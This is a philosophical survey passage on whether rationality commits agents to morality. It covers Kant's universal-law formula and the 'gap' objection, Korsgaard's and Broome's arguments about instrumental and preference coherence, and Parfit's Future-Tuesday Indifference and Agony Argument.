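Some terrible maxims also seem to pass the universal law test. Pendlebury discusses Korsgaard's example of killing out of hatred. If everyone killed the people they hated, such killing would be no harder for a hateful person, and a killer who did not mind the danger to himself could apparently will that everyone act as he does. Kant's requirement to treat humanity in every person as an end rules out such killings more directly, but it needs its own argument.

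### The alleged gap

Even where the test gives the right verdict, someone might ask why he should apply it to his maxims at all. In *Kant's Theory of Morals* (1979), Bruce Aune argued that Kant had moved without justification from a weak requirement to a much stronger one. Allison (1996), in *On the presumed gap in the derivation of the categorical imperative*, points out that this objection differs from the older complaint that Kant's formula is empty. The formula may rule out many maxims and still not follow from the premises.

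The two requirements are easy to confuse:

- Weak: act only on principles that it would be reasonable for anyone in your circumstances to act on.
- Strong: act only on principles that you can will everyone to act on.

Marina (1998), in *Kant's Derivation of the Formula of the Categorical Imperative*, illustrates the difference with a rational egoist who lies whenever lying will get him out of trouble. He meets the weak requirement because he accepts that lying is a sensible policy for anyone in trouble. But he does not will that everyone should lie, and he would much prefer that they didn't. Similarly, a chess player can agree that her opponent would be wise to attack her king while hoping that he won't.

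The first three steps of the derivation seem to support only the weak requirement, while the fourth states the strong one. The first three steps also fail to rule out other principles that apply whatever a person's ends are, even absurd ones such as Pendlebury's "do whatever Lytton Strachey would do in your situation", which refers to the English biographer. Aune gives the example of W. D. Ross, a moral philosopher who agreed that actions should conform to universally valid principles but rejected Kant's formula, apparently without contradicting himself. In 1999, Gaut and Kerstein described the existence of the gap as the received view in *The Derivation without the Gap*, though they rejected that view.

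Marina reports that Allison fills the gap with a premise he finds in Kant's later work, that rational agents are free to act independently of all their inclinations. If the egoist could set aside his desire to get out of trouble, merely having the desire does not justify his lie. A full justification would have to come from a principle that is valid whatever he wants.

Marina thinks that Kant does not need the extra premise, because the weak requirement is conditional. In her view, its instruction to choose effective means applies only to people who desire to fulfil their desires. But as the case of the woman with the toothache shows, the requirement to take the means to one's ends cannot depend on such a desire. And even if Marina were right about the weak requirement, she would still have to exclude the principle about Strachey.

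McCarty (2015) offers a more promising reply in *About the Groundwork*. He thinks Aune misunderstands what Kant means by conforming to universal law. Scientists assume that nature is a single lawful system before they discover any particular law, and events conform to law by fitting into that system. Similarly, a maxim conforms to universal law if it could belong to a single system of laws for everyone's conduct, which the maxim of false promising could not. This reading fits Kant's text well, since he immediately restates his formula in terms of laws of nature.

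On McCarty's reading, the strong requirement follows, but the egoist can now reject the first step. He accepts that his reasons must be good reasons for anyone in his position, but not that his maxims must fit into a common system with everyone else's. He will say that this reading makes the demand he was questioning part of the meaning of "law".

At this stage of the *Groundwork*, the egoist's complaint would not have troubled Kant much. He says that he has so far only analysed the ordinary idea of morality, and that anyone who believes morality is real must accept his principle. Pendlebury likewise argues that Kant relies here on the reader's everyday understanding of duty. Kant is therefore addressing people who already believe they have unconditional duties. He waits until the last part of the book to show that such duties exist.

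### The argument from freedom

There Kant tries to connect the moral law to something that even an egoist must accept about himself:

1. The will is a kind of cause, and every cause works according to a law.
2. A will is free if it can act without outside causes determining what it does.
3. So a free will must have a law, but the law cannot come from outside. The will must be a law to itself, which Kant calls autonomy.
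4. To be a law to itself, a will must act only on maxims that could also be universal laws, as the moral law requires.
5. A rational being can act only under the idea that it is free.
6. So every rational being with a will must regard itself as subject to the moral law.

To support the fifth step, Kant says that if you thought an outside impulse was steering your judgement, you would attribute the judgement to the impulse and not to your own reason. Korsgaard illustrates this with an imagined device in your brain that controls everything you think today. You decide to spend the morning working, then realise the device must have caused that decision. You rebel and decide to go shopping, then realise it must have caused that too. Trying to outguess the device will never help you decide what to do, so you have to make up your mind as if you were free.

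Kant adds that he does not need to prove that anyone really is free. If a being can act only under the idea of its freedom, the laws that would bind a free being also bind it.

The fifth step is persuasive, but the freedom it supports may be too weak for the rest of the argument. An egoist can weigh his options and regard the choice as up to him while assuming that he is choosing how to get what he wants. In explaining Allison's view, Marina distinguishes this freedom to choose means from the freedom to act independently of all one's inclinations. Kant needs the second kind, but someone who deliberates only about means may not have to assume that he has it.

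The gap reappears at the fourth step. The egoist might adopt as his own law the principle of always doing what best satisfies his desires. Kant would say that nature is then giving him the law through his desires. The egoist can answer that he has *chosen* to follow them. Korsgaard thinks Kant later came to see that even selfish people act on a principle they choose, the principle of self-love. She concludes that he still had to prove the connection between autonomy and morality.

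### The suspected circle and the fact of reason

Kant suspected that his argument was circular. He worried that we might consider ourselves free only because we think we are subject to moral laws, and then infer that we are subject to moral laws because we are free. Korsgaard finds this worry puzzling, since morality appears only in the argument's conclusion. She suggests that Kant was really worried about motivation, because he did not see how the mere thought of a law, with no desire behind it, could move anyone to act.

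Kant's solution is that we can consider ourselves from two standpoints. When we observe our actions, we see events in the natural world, which result from our desires. But we also use reason to form ideas that the senses could not supply, such as the idea of a first cause, so our reason is active independently of the senses. Kant thinks this entitles us to regard ourselves as also belonging to a "world of understanding", in which our wills are free. If we belonged only to that world, we would always act morally. Because we also have desires that can conflict with the moral law, we experience it as something we *ought* to obey.

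Korsgaard objects that we form such ideas through theoretical reason, and that this ability does not show that reason can govern what we do. Kant admits at the end of the book that nobody can explain how pure reason could be practical, that is, how it could move us to act without help from our desires. He also claims that even the worst scoundrel, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were honest and kind when he sees people who are. That may be true of many scoundrels, but if one felt no such wish, it would be hard to say what mistake in reasoning he had made.

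Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant reversed the argument. He treated our knowledge of the moral law as proof that we are free, instead of trying to derive the law from freedom. He called our consciousness of this law a "fact of reason". Kleingeld notes in *Moral consciousness and the 'fact of reason'* that Kant introduced this idea while arguing that pure reason is practical.

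Kant gives the example of a man whose ruler threatens to execute him unless he gives false evidence against an honourable person. The man may not be sure that he would refuse, but he will admit that he *could*, however much he loves life. In a passage that Darwall quotes in *History of Modern Ethics*, Kant explains that the man judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to, and that without the moral law he would never have known that he was free.

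Some commentators regard this as a retreat into dogmatism. Korsgaard replies that Kant does argue for what the moral law requires, by deriving the universal-law formula. He takes as given that this law has authority over us, but an egoist doubts that authority. If Kant starts from there, he may convince people who feel bound by morality that they are free, but he is no longer deriving morality from rationality alone. He acknowledged this openly and said that philosophers had looked for such a derivation in vain.

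### Reason without morality

If people know the moral law only because they find it in themselves, a being could reason well and not find it. Kant accepts this possibility in a note that Korsgaard quotes from *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793). He imagines that "the most rational being of this world" might need incentives that come from the things it desires. It might think as rationally as possible about what would give it the most of what it wants, and how to get it, without ever suspecting that there could be a moral law. Kant adds that if this law were not given to us from within, no amount of subtle reasoning would produce it or win us over to it.

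This last remark matters because people can have commitments they have never noticed. Someone who accepts the axioms of geometry, for example, is committed to theorems she has never heard of. If the moral law were implicit in reasoning about means and ends in the same way, a being that reasoned well enough should eventually discover it, but Kant denies that it would.

Kant makes a related point in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he says that even a race of devils could set up a state, provided that they were intelligent. The devils all need laws to protect them, though each would secretly like to be exempt. Under a well-designed constitution, their selfish aims counteract one another, so they become good citizens without becoming morally good, and behave in public much as they would if they had no bad intentions. Gauthier's constrained maximisers also cooperate without caring about one another,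 but they restrain themselves, whereas the devils need a state to restrain them.

The passage about devils proves less than the note in *Religion*. The devils might know the moral law and choose to ignore it, and Kant could then still call them irrational. The being in the note has never had any idea of the law, and Kant does not suggest that it has reasoned badly.

That being is hard to reconcile with the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that every rational being with a will must act under the idea of freedom and is therefore subject to the moral law. Kant might say that reason can serve this being's desires but cannot by itself move it to act, so it lacks the kind of freedom from which the moral law follows. This would fit Kong's (2012) argument in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives* that, for Kant, the norms of skill and prudence are independent of the categorical imperative.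 Korsgaard thinks Kant should not have allowed for such a being, because she holds that both hypothetical and categorical imperatives come from the nature of willing.

Judging by these later texts, Kant thinks that *full* rationality commits an agent to further values. He cannot hold the stronger view that means-end coherence or agency alone does so, because the being in the note pursues its ends coherently and has no moral commitments. A fully rational being is one whose reason can move it to act without help from its desires. Kant believes that human beings have reason of this kind, and the evidence he finally offers is that they are aware of being under moral obligations.

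## Whether the instrumental requirement can stand alone

Kant describes a being that reasons perfectly about how to get what it wants but has no idea of a moral law. It meets the requirements to take the means to its ends and to keep its preferences consistent. Christine Korsgaard and John Broome have each argued that nobody can be subject to these requirements alone. According to Korsgaard, people have to take the means to their ends only if there are also norms about which ends to adopt. According to Broome, rules of consistency forbid nothing until we judge which differences between outcomes justify a preference. Both arguments start from something that most Humeans accept, so they are more likely than Parfit's to persuade a Humean.

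### Korsgaard's argument

Most philosophers take the instrumental requirement for granted and argue about whether there are any others. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997), Korsgaard asks where this requirement gets its authority. Realists treat it as a truth that we recognise. She objects that they cannot explain why recognising it would move anyone, and she objects to Parfit's view of reasons in much the same way. Humeans start from what moves people, but she argues that they cannot explain how the requirement could guide anyone.

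One of her examples is Howard, whose fear of needles keeps him from getting the treatment he needs. He seems to be failing to take the means to his own health. But if a person's end is simply whatever he actually pursues, then Howard's end is a life without needles, and staying away from the clinic is an effective means to it. On this account, neither Howard nor anyone else ever makes a mistake, because we can always describe what people do as a means to something they are pursuing.

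We can set out the argument in five steps:

1. A requirement can guide people only if they could violate it.
2. If a person's end is whatever they in fact pursue, they never fail to take what they believe to be the means to it.
3. So if there is an instrumental requirement, having an end must be a commitment that can outlast a contrary desire.
4. A commitment can have authority over contrary desires only if there are norms that tell us to adopt ends.
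5. So there is an instrumental requirement only if there are also norms that tell us to adopt ends.

If this is right, nobody can coherently hold that the instrumental requirement is the only requirement of practical reason.

The second step is true, but few Humeans have to accept the account of ends that it describes. Hubin, for example, thinks ends are things a person values for their own sake. On his view, someone can value an end, know that certain acts are necessary to it, and never feel any motivation to do them. Howard may be like this. A Humean can also accept the third step by saying that having an end involves intending it. If Howard has decided to get better and has booked an appointment, he may well still intend to get better after he sees the needle, even if he loses his courage.

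### What kind of norm the argument supports

The fourth step is much harder to defend. Suppose a man loses his temper and resolves to ruin his brother's business. By the next morning he has calmed down and would rather stay in bed. If his resolution still has authority over this desire, perhaps that is because people ought to stick to what they have chosen until they find some reason to reconsider. This norm explains how a commitment can outlast a contrary desire and how people can fail to keep it. But the norm isn't a moral one, because it applies to whatever a person has chosen and so supports the plan against the brother just as much as Howard's plan to get better.

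Korsgaard might want something stronger. If the man does not think his decision gives him a reason to act, it is hard to see how it could give him a reason to take the means. So perhaps he has to think the end is worth pursuing. But he may well think it is, if he believes his brother deserves to be ruined.

Korsgaard draws the still stronger conclusion that there must be *required* ends. But even if every end needs the support of some norm, it does not follow that there is an end everyone must adopt. Similarly, if drivers may park only where some rule permits it, it does not follow that there is a place where every driver must park. Korsgaard therefore needs a further argument, and she offers one in her theory of self-constitution, according to which people make themselves into agents by the principles they act on.

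### Whether ends need any support

One can also deny that the instrumental requirement depends on any norm for adopting ends. On the wide reading, the requirement does not require Howard to have the treatment, since he can also comply by giving up his end. So it can apply to him even if he has no reason for his end. Similarly, the rule against contradictory beliefs applies to people whether or not either belief is well supported.

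A defender of Korsgaard could point out that this requires little of Howard. He could give up his end whenever he sees a needle and take it up again on the bus home. He would be coherent at every moment but would never get better. To criticise him, we need a norm against dropping intentions so easily. That seems right, but such a norm would only require people to stick to their choices, whatever they are.

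A better reply is that contradictory beliefs are a problem because beliefs are supposed to be true, and two contradictory beliefs cannot both be. If no end is worth having, it is less clear why a person's intentions should fit together. This is close to the question Broome could not answer, whether anyone has reason to be coherent. The wide reading explains what the requirement is without mentioning any ends that people ought to have, but it does not explain why anyone should care about meeting it, which is what Korsgaard was asking. One possible answer is that coherent people tend to get more of what they want, but that answer does not support the Kantian view.

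Some philosophers, called cognitivists, think the requirement comes from the rationality of belief. Suppose that intending to live involves believing that one will live. The man on the windowsill of the burning hotel then believes that he will live and that he will live only if he jumps, but he does not believe that he will jump. His beliefs do not fit together, and we can criticise them without judging his ends. One difficulty is that people often intend to do things they are not sure they will do. Someone can intend to give up smoking, for instance, while seriously doubting that she will.

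*The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* also rejects Korsgaard's conclusion and defends Kant's view that there can be instrumental norms without moral ones. It points out that which means will achieve an end is a theoretical question, about what is the case. This is true, but the man on the windowsill has already answered that question correctly, so we still need to explain what is wrong with him.

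### Wallace on choosing what one does not endorse

In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) criticises the account of choice behind Korsgaard's argument. On that account, choosing to do something means accepting a general principle about which features of one's circumstances are reasons to do it. This would mean that people always endorse the ends they choose, at least to some extent.

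Wallace doubts that the instrumental requirement applies only to ends that the person considers good, because people can be very clever in pursuing ends they consider bad. His example is the extraordinary talent that many of us have for procrastinating. This cleverness looks like a kind of instrumental rationality, even though the procrastinator thinks he ought to be doing something else. Wallace still sees the appeal of the restriction, since nobody has to take the means to every passing desire.

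Suppose that on the first warm day of the summer term, a lecturer goes to the beach instead of teaching her class. She thinks a day in the surf would be pleasant, but she does not believe that this is a reason to miss the class. If choosing to go meant accepting a principle in favour of going, she could not have chosen to go.

Korsgaard has suggested that people who act against their own judgement treat the moment as an exception. Wallace replies that this could mean two things. If the lecturer decides that it is all right to miss the class just this once, she is not acting against her judgement. If she knowingly breaks a principle that she still accepts, then choosing to miss the class did not consist in accepting a principle that supports missing it.

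Korsgaard also argues that without some general principle, we could not distinguish a person's actions from events that merely happen in her body. A person could fail to carry through a choice, and Korsgaard thinks only a principle can make sense of such a failure. Wallace agrees that failure must be possible, but he thinks a plan is enough to make it possible. If the lecturer plans to go to the beach and gives up halfway, she has failed to carry out her plan, whatever she thinks of the plan. Even when a choice does rest on a judgement about reasons, the principle may be very modest. Someone who goes to an action film because she is in the mood for one may accept only that, other things being equal, people have reason to see the kind of film they are in the mood for.

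These examples count strongly against the fourth step of Korsgaard's argument. If the lecturer sets out for the beach and then refuses to board the only bus that goes there, she makes a mistake besides missing her class. The instrumental requirement seems to apply to her even though she does not endorse her end. The main way to resist this conclusion is to deny that anyone ever knowingly acts against their better judgement, which is hard to believe.

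### Doubts about the requirement itself

In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay agrees with Korsgaard that something is wrong with the usual Humean view, but draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that there is an instrumental norm and that it depends on further norms of reason. Finlay replies that if it depends on them, there is no instrumental norm either. He thinks this is what Hume believed.

Finlay proposes that a genuine command of reason must be possible to violate and reasonable to expect of a person. The simplest version of the instrumental norm requires us to take every means to whatever we desire, which is too much to expect because some of those means are beyond us. Finlay therefore limits the norm to means that the person believes to be possible and necessary, and allows the person to give up the end instead. He also requires only that the person try to take the means, since someone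 who tries but falls over because his shoelaces are tied together is not irrational.

But Finlay thinks the norm is still unreasonable if an end is just something a person desires. Someone might value world peace for its own sake but give up hope because she believes the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population. The norm would then require her to either begin the slaughter or stop valuing peace, which is absurd. So an end must be something a person wills, not just something she desires.

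Finlay argues that no version of the norm passes both tests. The tests could conflict because the more closely willing an end resembles actually pursuing it, the more reasonable it is to expect people who will the end to take the means, but the harder it is to see how they could fail to do so.

Finlay has to explain away some familiar examples of incoherence. He might say that the man on the windowsill does not really intend to live, but it is harder to deny that Hooker's braggart intends to impress people, since he is clearly trying to do so when he brags. Even so, Finlay shows that Korsgaard's argument works only against people who already accept the instrumental norm. A Humean who gives up that norm can agree with every step of her argument without having to adopt any ends.

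Raz argued in 2005 that instrumental rationality is a myth, but most philosophers now think his objections apply to all requirements of coherence. In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan thinks that the instrumental requirement has special problems and that much of what we call instrumental reasoning is something else. Suppose I intend to respect your privacy, so I knock before entering your room. Knocking is what respecting your privacy consists in here, not a means of producing a state of affairs in which your privacy is respected. Sylvan would replace the order of means and ends with an order of acts that people do for the sake of things they value.

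On Sylvan's view, our actions fit together only in the light of our values. This does not help Korsgaard, because the values in question are whatever the agent happens to value. A father who cares more about his family's honour than about his daughter could arrange his whole life around honour, and his actions would have this kind of order. Sylvan also explicitly rejects the view that the order comes from a categorical imperative.

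### The dilemma for Humean constructivism

The philosopher Sharon Street tries to keep the instrumental requirement without requiring any particular ends. She is a Humean constructivist, which means she thinks a person's reasons depend on what follows from the values the person already has. She thinks there are no values that everyone must have just because they value something, but that people make a mistake if they neglect the means to what they value.

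Some Kantians argue that this position is unstable. If Street denies that the instrumental requirement has any authority, she can no longer say that a person's values commit them to anything. If she accepts its authority, she has to consider that some means are necessary to every end. Whether someone wants to study philosophy, play chess or start a family, they have to be alive to do it. So everyone has an instrumental reason to stay alive, and this reason is categorical in the sense that it does not depend on which ends they have.

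Street must accept the instrumental requirement because her account of reasons relies on it. But the requirement gives people only a limited reason to stay alive. A mother who can save her child only by dying needs to stay alive until she does so, but her end gives her no reason to survive beyond that point. Someone with no ends would have no reason to stay alive either, because the wide reading allows people to comply with the requirement by giving up their ends. Everyone else would have reason to stay alive only as a means to their ends. The Kantian has found something nearly every agent will want, but has not shown that anyone must care about it for its own sake. Kantians also recognise that they need another argument to get from a person's concern for her own agency to concern for other people.

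### Maurice and the mountains

Korsgaard's Howard escapes criticism if we can always describe his end to suit his behaviour. Broome noticed a similar problem with preferences, which people can make consistent by redescribing their options.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) defines a Humean as someone who thinks that no preference is irrational on its own. A moderate Humean, unlike an extreme one, also thinks that some preferences are irrational in combination. Most modern Humeans are moderate, and they usually accept transitivity, the rule that if you prefer A to B and B to C, it is irrational to prefer C to A.

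In Broome's example, Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. But Maurice has a sensible reason for each one, as Filipović (2024) explains in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome. Cities bore him, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. But he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering, so he would rather go mountaineering. He doesn't feel cowardly choosing Rome over mountaineering, because he thinks that choice makes him look cultured.

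An obvious response is that "staying at home" covers two different things. Maurice likes staying at home when he has only turned down Rome, and he dislikes staying at home after refusing the mountains. From best to worst, his options are then:

- staying at home after turning down Rome
- going to Rome
- going mountaineering
- staying at home after refusing the mountains

There is no circle in this list, so Maurice is consistent after all.

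But we can do this with any preferences. Suppose we always include the rejected alternative in an outcome's description. Maurice's three choices then involve six outcomes, because Rome instead of home is a different outcome from Rome instead of mountaineering, and home and mountaineering each divide in the same way. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in two preferences, as B does when someone prefers A to B and B to C. None of the six outcomes appears in more than one of Maurice's preferences, so transitivity cannot rule out any combination of those preferences.

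Filipović shows why this matters with a less sympathetic example, Herb, who wants only the highest return from his shares. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Herb seems clearly irrational, but he is as consistent as Maurice if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes.

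Broome considers two ways to prevent this. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes however they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in such a way. The two rules have much the same effect. Maurice may distinguish the two ways of staying at home if one really is cowardly, because cowardice makes an outcome worse, but Herb may not distinguish the two purchases of Fiat shares, because nothing about them justifies preferring one to the other.

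Either rule implies that some preferences are irrational whatever else a person prefers, and no Humean can accept that. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either become an extreme Humean or give up Humeanism.

A Humean might try to avoid this by showing that people with circular preferences can lose money. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for the mountains. He would pay a pound to exchange it for a trip to Rome, another pound to stay at home instead, and a third to go to the mountains after all. He ends up where he started, but three pounds poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. Filipović thinks this argument helps the Humean only if we assume that the outcomes are simply goods that people can exchange, like tickets. Maurice can say that the final offer turned a pleasant weekend at home into a cowardly one, so he was paying to escape something he had never agreed to.

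### Letting the agent decide which differences count

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses a more promising reply by James Dreier. Dreier thinks Maurice's own preferences can settle whether the two ways of staying at home are different. We can ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home after turning down only Rome. He could never face this choice, because if he stayed at home when mountaineering was on offer, he would be turning down mountaineering too. But he can imagine staying at home without any cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If he would, his preferences are consistent. If he had not noticed the circle, or does not care which alternative he turned down, they are irrational.

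Broome replies that this leaves a person's practical preferences, those between options they could actually choose between, completely unconstrained. However circular these preferences are, they will be consistent with some set of preferences about imaginary choices. Herb can say he would also prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen, if he could ever choose between them.

This is true, but it doesn't obviously refute Dreier. Many people with circular preferences do not care which alternative they turned down, and his test counts them as irrational using only their own standards. Filipović's stronger objection is that anyone whose feelings are odd enough passes the test. Herb does care which alternative he turned down, and his preferences look no less circular once we know what he would choose in impossible situations. Ignoring differences that consist only in what else was on offer would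 not help. Herb could say instead that Italian shares will do worse than German ones because of Italy's subordination to Germany in the Second World War, and let this belief influence him only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen.

Mamou raises another difficulty for Dreier with the example of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick in Rome if she knows that she could have stayed at home. In her case, we need to divide the outcome of going to Rome, so asking about different ways of staying at home would miss the relevant distinction. Dreier could ask about every option in turn, but then even a simple decision would involve many imaginary comparisons.

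Mamou prefers to say that Broome's problem lies outside decision theory. The theory assumes a description that includes everything the agent cares about, then tests whether the agent's preferences are consistent. Maurice must settle on one description. His preferences are consistent if it mentions cowardice and inconsistent if it correctly leaves cowardice out.

In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. Most people would rather save 200 of them for certain than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the options are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody will die to the certainty that 400 will. The numbers are the same in both versions, so people usually conclude that these preferences are inconsistent. As Mamou points out, they are assuming that being saved and not dying are the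 same outcome.

This is a fair account of what decision theory does, but it doesn't solve Broome's problem, because someone still has to say which descriptions are acceptable. Mamou admits that an argument against the Humean might succeed at that point. If the only test is whether a description includes everything the agent cares about, Herb passes it.

Broome's solution has difficulties too. Filipović imagines that Maurice would spend the weekend at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is hard to say whether feeling silly makes the weekend worse in the way that cowardice does, or whether it is more like Herb's hatred of certain shares. To decide, we need to know whether the feeling justifies a preference, which is what we were supposed to learn from Broome's rule. Filipović suggests giving up the redescriptions and accepting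 that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. Maurice's preferences would then be circular but rational. A Humean could accept this, but would have to explain which domains transitivity applies to, and it is hard to see how to do that by appealing to consistency alone.

Broome seems to have found a gap in the moderate Humean's position. Dreier's test fills part of it, but a Humean who wants to call Herb irrational still needs some view about which differences are worth caring about.

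### How far Broome's argument is from morality

Such a view need not include any concern for other people. The judgement about Maurice is only that cowardice can make his weekend worse. Broome's rule also covers when it is rational to have *some* preference between two outcomes, but not which one to prefer. The destruction of the world differs from a scratched finger in a way that could justify a preference. To criticise Hume's character for preferring the destruction of the world, we would have to add that the difference justifies only the opposite preference. Broome may well believe this, since he thinks a difference in how good the outcomes are is what justifies a preference, but his argument about Maurice does not establish it.

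One could get much closer to morality by adding that it makes no difference *whose* pain it is. Broome's requirement of indifference would then forbid people to prefer, everything else being equal, that a stranger suffer instead of them, which is a form of impartiality. But an egoist will say that this difference matters a great deal. His preferences are also consistent without any redescription, so there is no circle for the rule to remove. He prefers a stranger's agony to his own toothache, his own toothache to his own agony, and the stranger's agony to his own.

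## Whether coherent agents with strange or cruel aims are irrational

An egoist who prefers a stranger's agony to his own toothache is callous, but his preferences are consistent, and consistency is the only test a moderate Humean can apply to them. Parfit thought that someone could be consistent and well informed but still irrational, and he used an imaginary man as an example.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

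In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a man who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. He is indifferent to pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday, but once Tuesday arrives, he minds pain that day as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday Indifference.

Suppose the man needs an operation. It will cause him 100 units of pain if he has it next Tuesday and 1 unit if he has it on Wednesday. He chooses Tuesday, and he would choose it even if the pain were ten times worse. He has no false beliefs. He knows how much the operation will hurt on each day, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar.

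The man with Future-Tuesday Indifference prefers the greater pain simply because it will come on a Tuesday, and Parfit says that this is no reason to prefer it. Parfit does not object to a preference just because it is unusual. He calls wanting there to be parsley on the moon, an example from Thomas Nagel, "an excellent whim". He also accepts that it is not always irrational to choose the worse of two pains, since a person might do so as a penance or to toughen himself up, but the man with Future-Tuesday Indifference has no such purpose.

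Although some people think the example is too crazy to discuss, it resembles something very common, the bias towards the near, as Parfit said in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995). People often put off an ordeal even though they know that the delay will make it worse. Parfit also imagines a man whose attitude falls between these two, who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because the three weeks count as only one and a half. His concern halves at an arbitrary point, whereas the ordinary bias at least varies with how far away the pain is.

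The comparison answers the complaint that nobody could assess such a strange pattern of concern, but it does not show that the pattern is irrational. A Humean who sees no mistake in the ordinary bias can also see none in the cruder ones. Parfit still needs us to agree that certain lines are arbitrary and that drawing them is a failure of reason.

### Street's defence

Sharon Street, a Humean constructivist, defends the man in her 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. As Chappell (2009) explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Street thinks we can imagine him in two ways, and that he is less clearly irrational once we decide which we mean.

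Perhaps his concern changes at midnight, so that on Monday he is indifferent to the next day's agony and on Tuesday he is appalled by it. This reading fits Parfit's description best. The man's earlier and later selves then work against each other, almost as if a new person took over his body once a week. On Monday he arranges for the pain to fall on Tuesday, when he will try to undo the arrangement.

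This divided man can lose money for nothing. Suppose he has booked the operation for Wednesday, and he would rather lose two pounds than suffer a unit of pain. On Monday the clinic offers to move the operation to Tuesday for a pound. He agrees, because he doesn't care about Tuesday's 100 units of pain and wants to avoid Wednesday's 1. On Tuesday morning the clinic offers to move it back for another pound, and he agrees again. He is back to his original booking and two pounds poorer, which he did not want on either day.

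He can avoid this loss if he realises on Monday that he will change his mind, because he can then see that the first pound would buy him nothing. Or he could pay the clinic to ignore whatever he says on Tuesday. He would then suffer 100 units of pain instead of 1. That is a good result by his standards on Monday but a terrible one by his standards on Tuesday, so whether he has lost overall depends on which day's standards we use.

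The loss comes from a change in his preferences, which are consistent at any one time. Someone who pays to join a gym on Sunday and pays to cancel on Monday loses money in the same way. If the divided man seems to be doing something wrong, our objection may be partly moral, because on Monday he imposes agony on someone who will protest when it comes.

Street's other version of the man, whom she calls Indy, has the same attitude toward Tuesday pain all week, and is indifferent to it even while he is feeling it. Some bizarre evolutionary history has made him enter a state of detachment every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but does not really suffer from it. Street argues that when we imagine Indy in detail, he no longer seems so obviously irrational. He is also so unlike anyone we have met that our first reaction to him may be unreliable.

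The clinic cannot exploit Indy. He might pay a pound on Monday to move the operation to Tuesday, but he will not pay to move it back, and on Wednesday he will still think the pound well spent. In effect, he adds up the pain he will feel on every day except Tuesday and prefers whichever outcome has the lowest total. Since he always ranks outcomes by this total, his preferences cannot be circular or reverse from one day to the next.

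### Chappell's third reading

Chappell thinks Indy is a poor example of someone with strange aims. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might one day notice that he no longer minded his pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So his indifference depends on how the pain feels, which is different on Tuesdays, rather than on what day he thinks it is, and it is ordinary to prefer to have pain when it won't make you suffer.

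To test Parfit's claim, Chappell keeps the experience the same and varies only the day. He imagines a man whose psychology does not change during the week and who discounts Tuesday's pain because it is *Tuesday's*. If this man wrongly believed that it was Wednesday, the pain would feel as agonising as it does on any other day. Chappell then offers a choice:

- On Tuesday, a machine will give you the experience of intense suffering. If necessary, it will first make you believe that it is Wednesday, so that you cannot detach yourself from the pain.
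- On Wednesday, the machine will give you the experience of moderate suffering.

Chappell asks whether Indy, who is supposedly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, would choose intense suffering on a future Tuesday or moderate suffering on another day. Anyone who is really indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy does so, he no longer seems reasonable. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays.

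This is a good reply to Street's attempt to make the man seem sensible. But Chappell's man is no easier to exploit than Indy, because his ranking of outcomes is just as stable. He might pay to stop the pain while the machine deceives him about the date, but anyone can lose money by believing a lie. So if he is irrational, it is not because his preferences are inconsistent or lead him into a sure loss. That makes him a better example for Parfit than either of Street's versions.

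It is still hard to imagine what this man is like on a Tuesday when he knows what day it is. If the pain is as bad as ever, we would expect him to want it to stop, and if he doesn't, we may doubt that it is as bad. Chappell's machine avoids this difficulty by hiding the date. The choice itself is easy enough to understand, since the man knows exactly how each option will feel and chooses the worse one.

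### The agony argument

In *On What Matters*, Parfit used a broader argument that does not depend on the calendar. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls it the Agony Argument and notes that it is the only one of Parfit's arguments against desire-based theories that Parfit calls decisive. It runs as follows:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. Someone might know that an event will cause them agony and, even after ideal deliberation, have no present desire to avoid it.
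3. On desire-based theories, this person has no reason now to want to avoid the agony.
4. So desire-based theories are false.

Many desire-based theorists accept that people who do not care about morality may have no reason to be moral. Parfit's argument starts from the claim that everyone has reason to avoid agony, which is much harder to deny.

One might object to the second step that nobody thinking clearly would be indifferent to their own agony. Parfit considered this sort of reply in 1984. If "thinking clearly" rules out such indifference by definition, the theorist has already decided that the indifference is irrational. If the reply is a prediction about people, it is hard to know whether it is true, and it would not explain what was wrong with someone who was an exception. Sobel accepts the second step. Giving people a vivid impression of the agony to come would end most real cases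 of indifference, but perhaps not every possible one.

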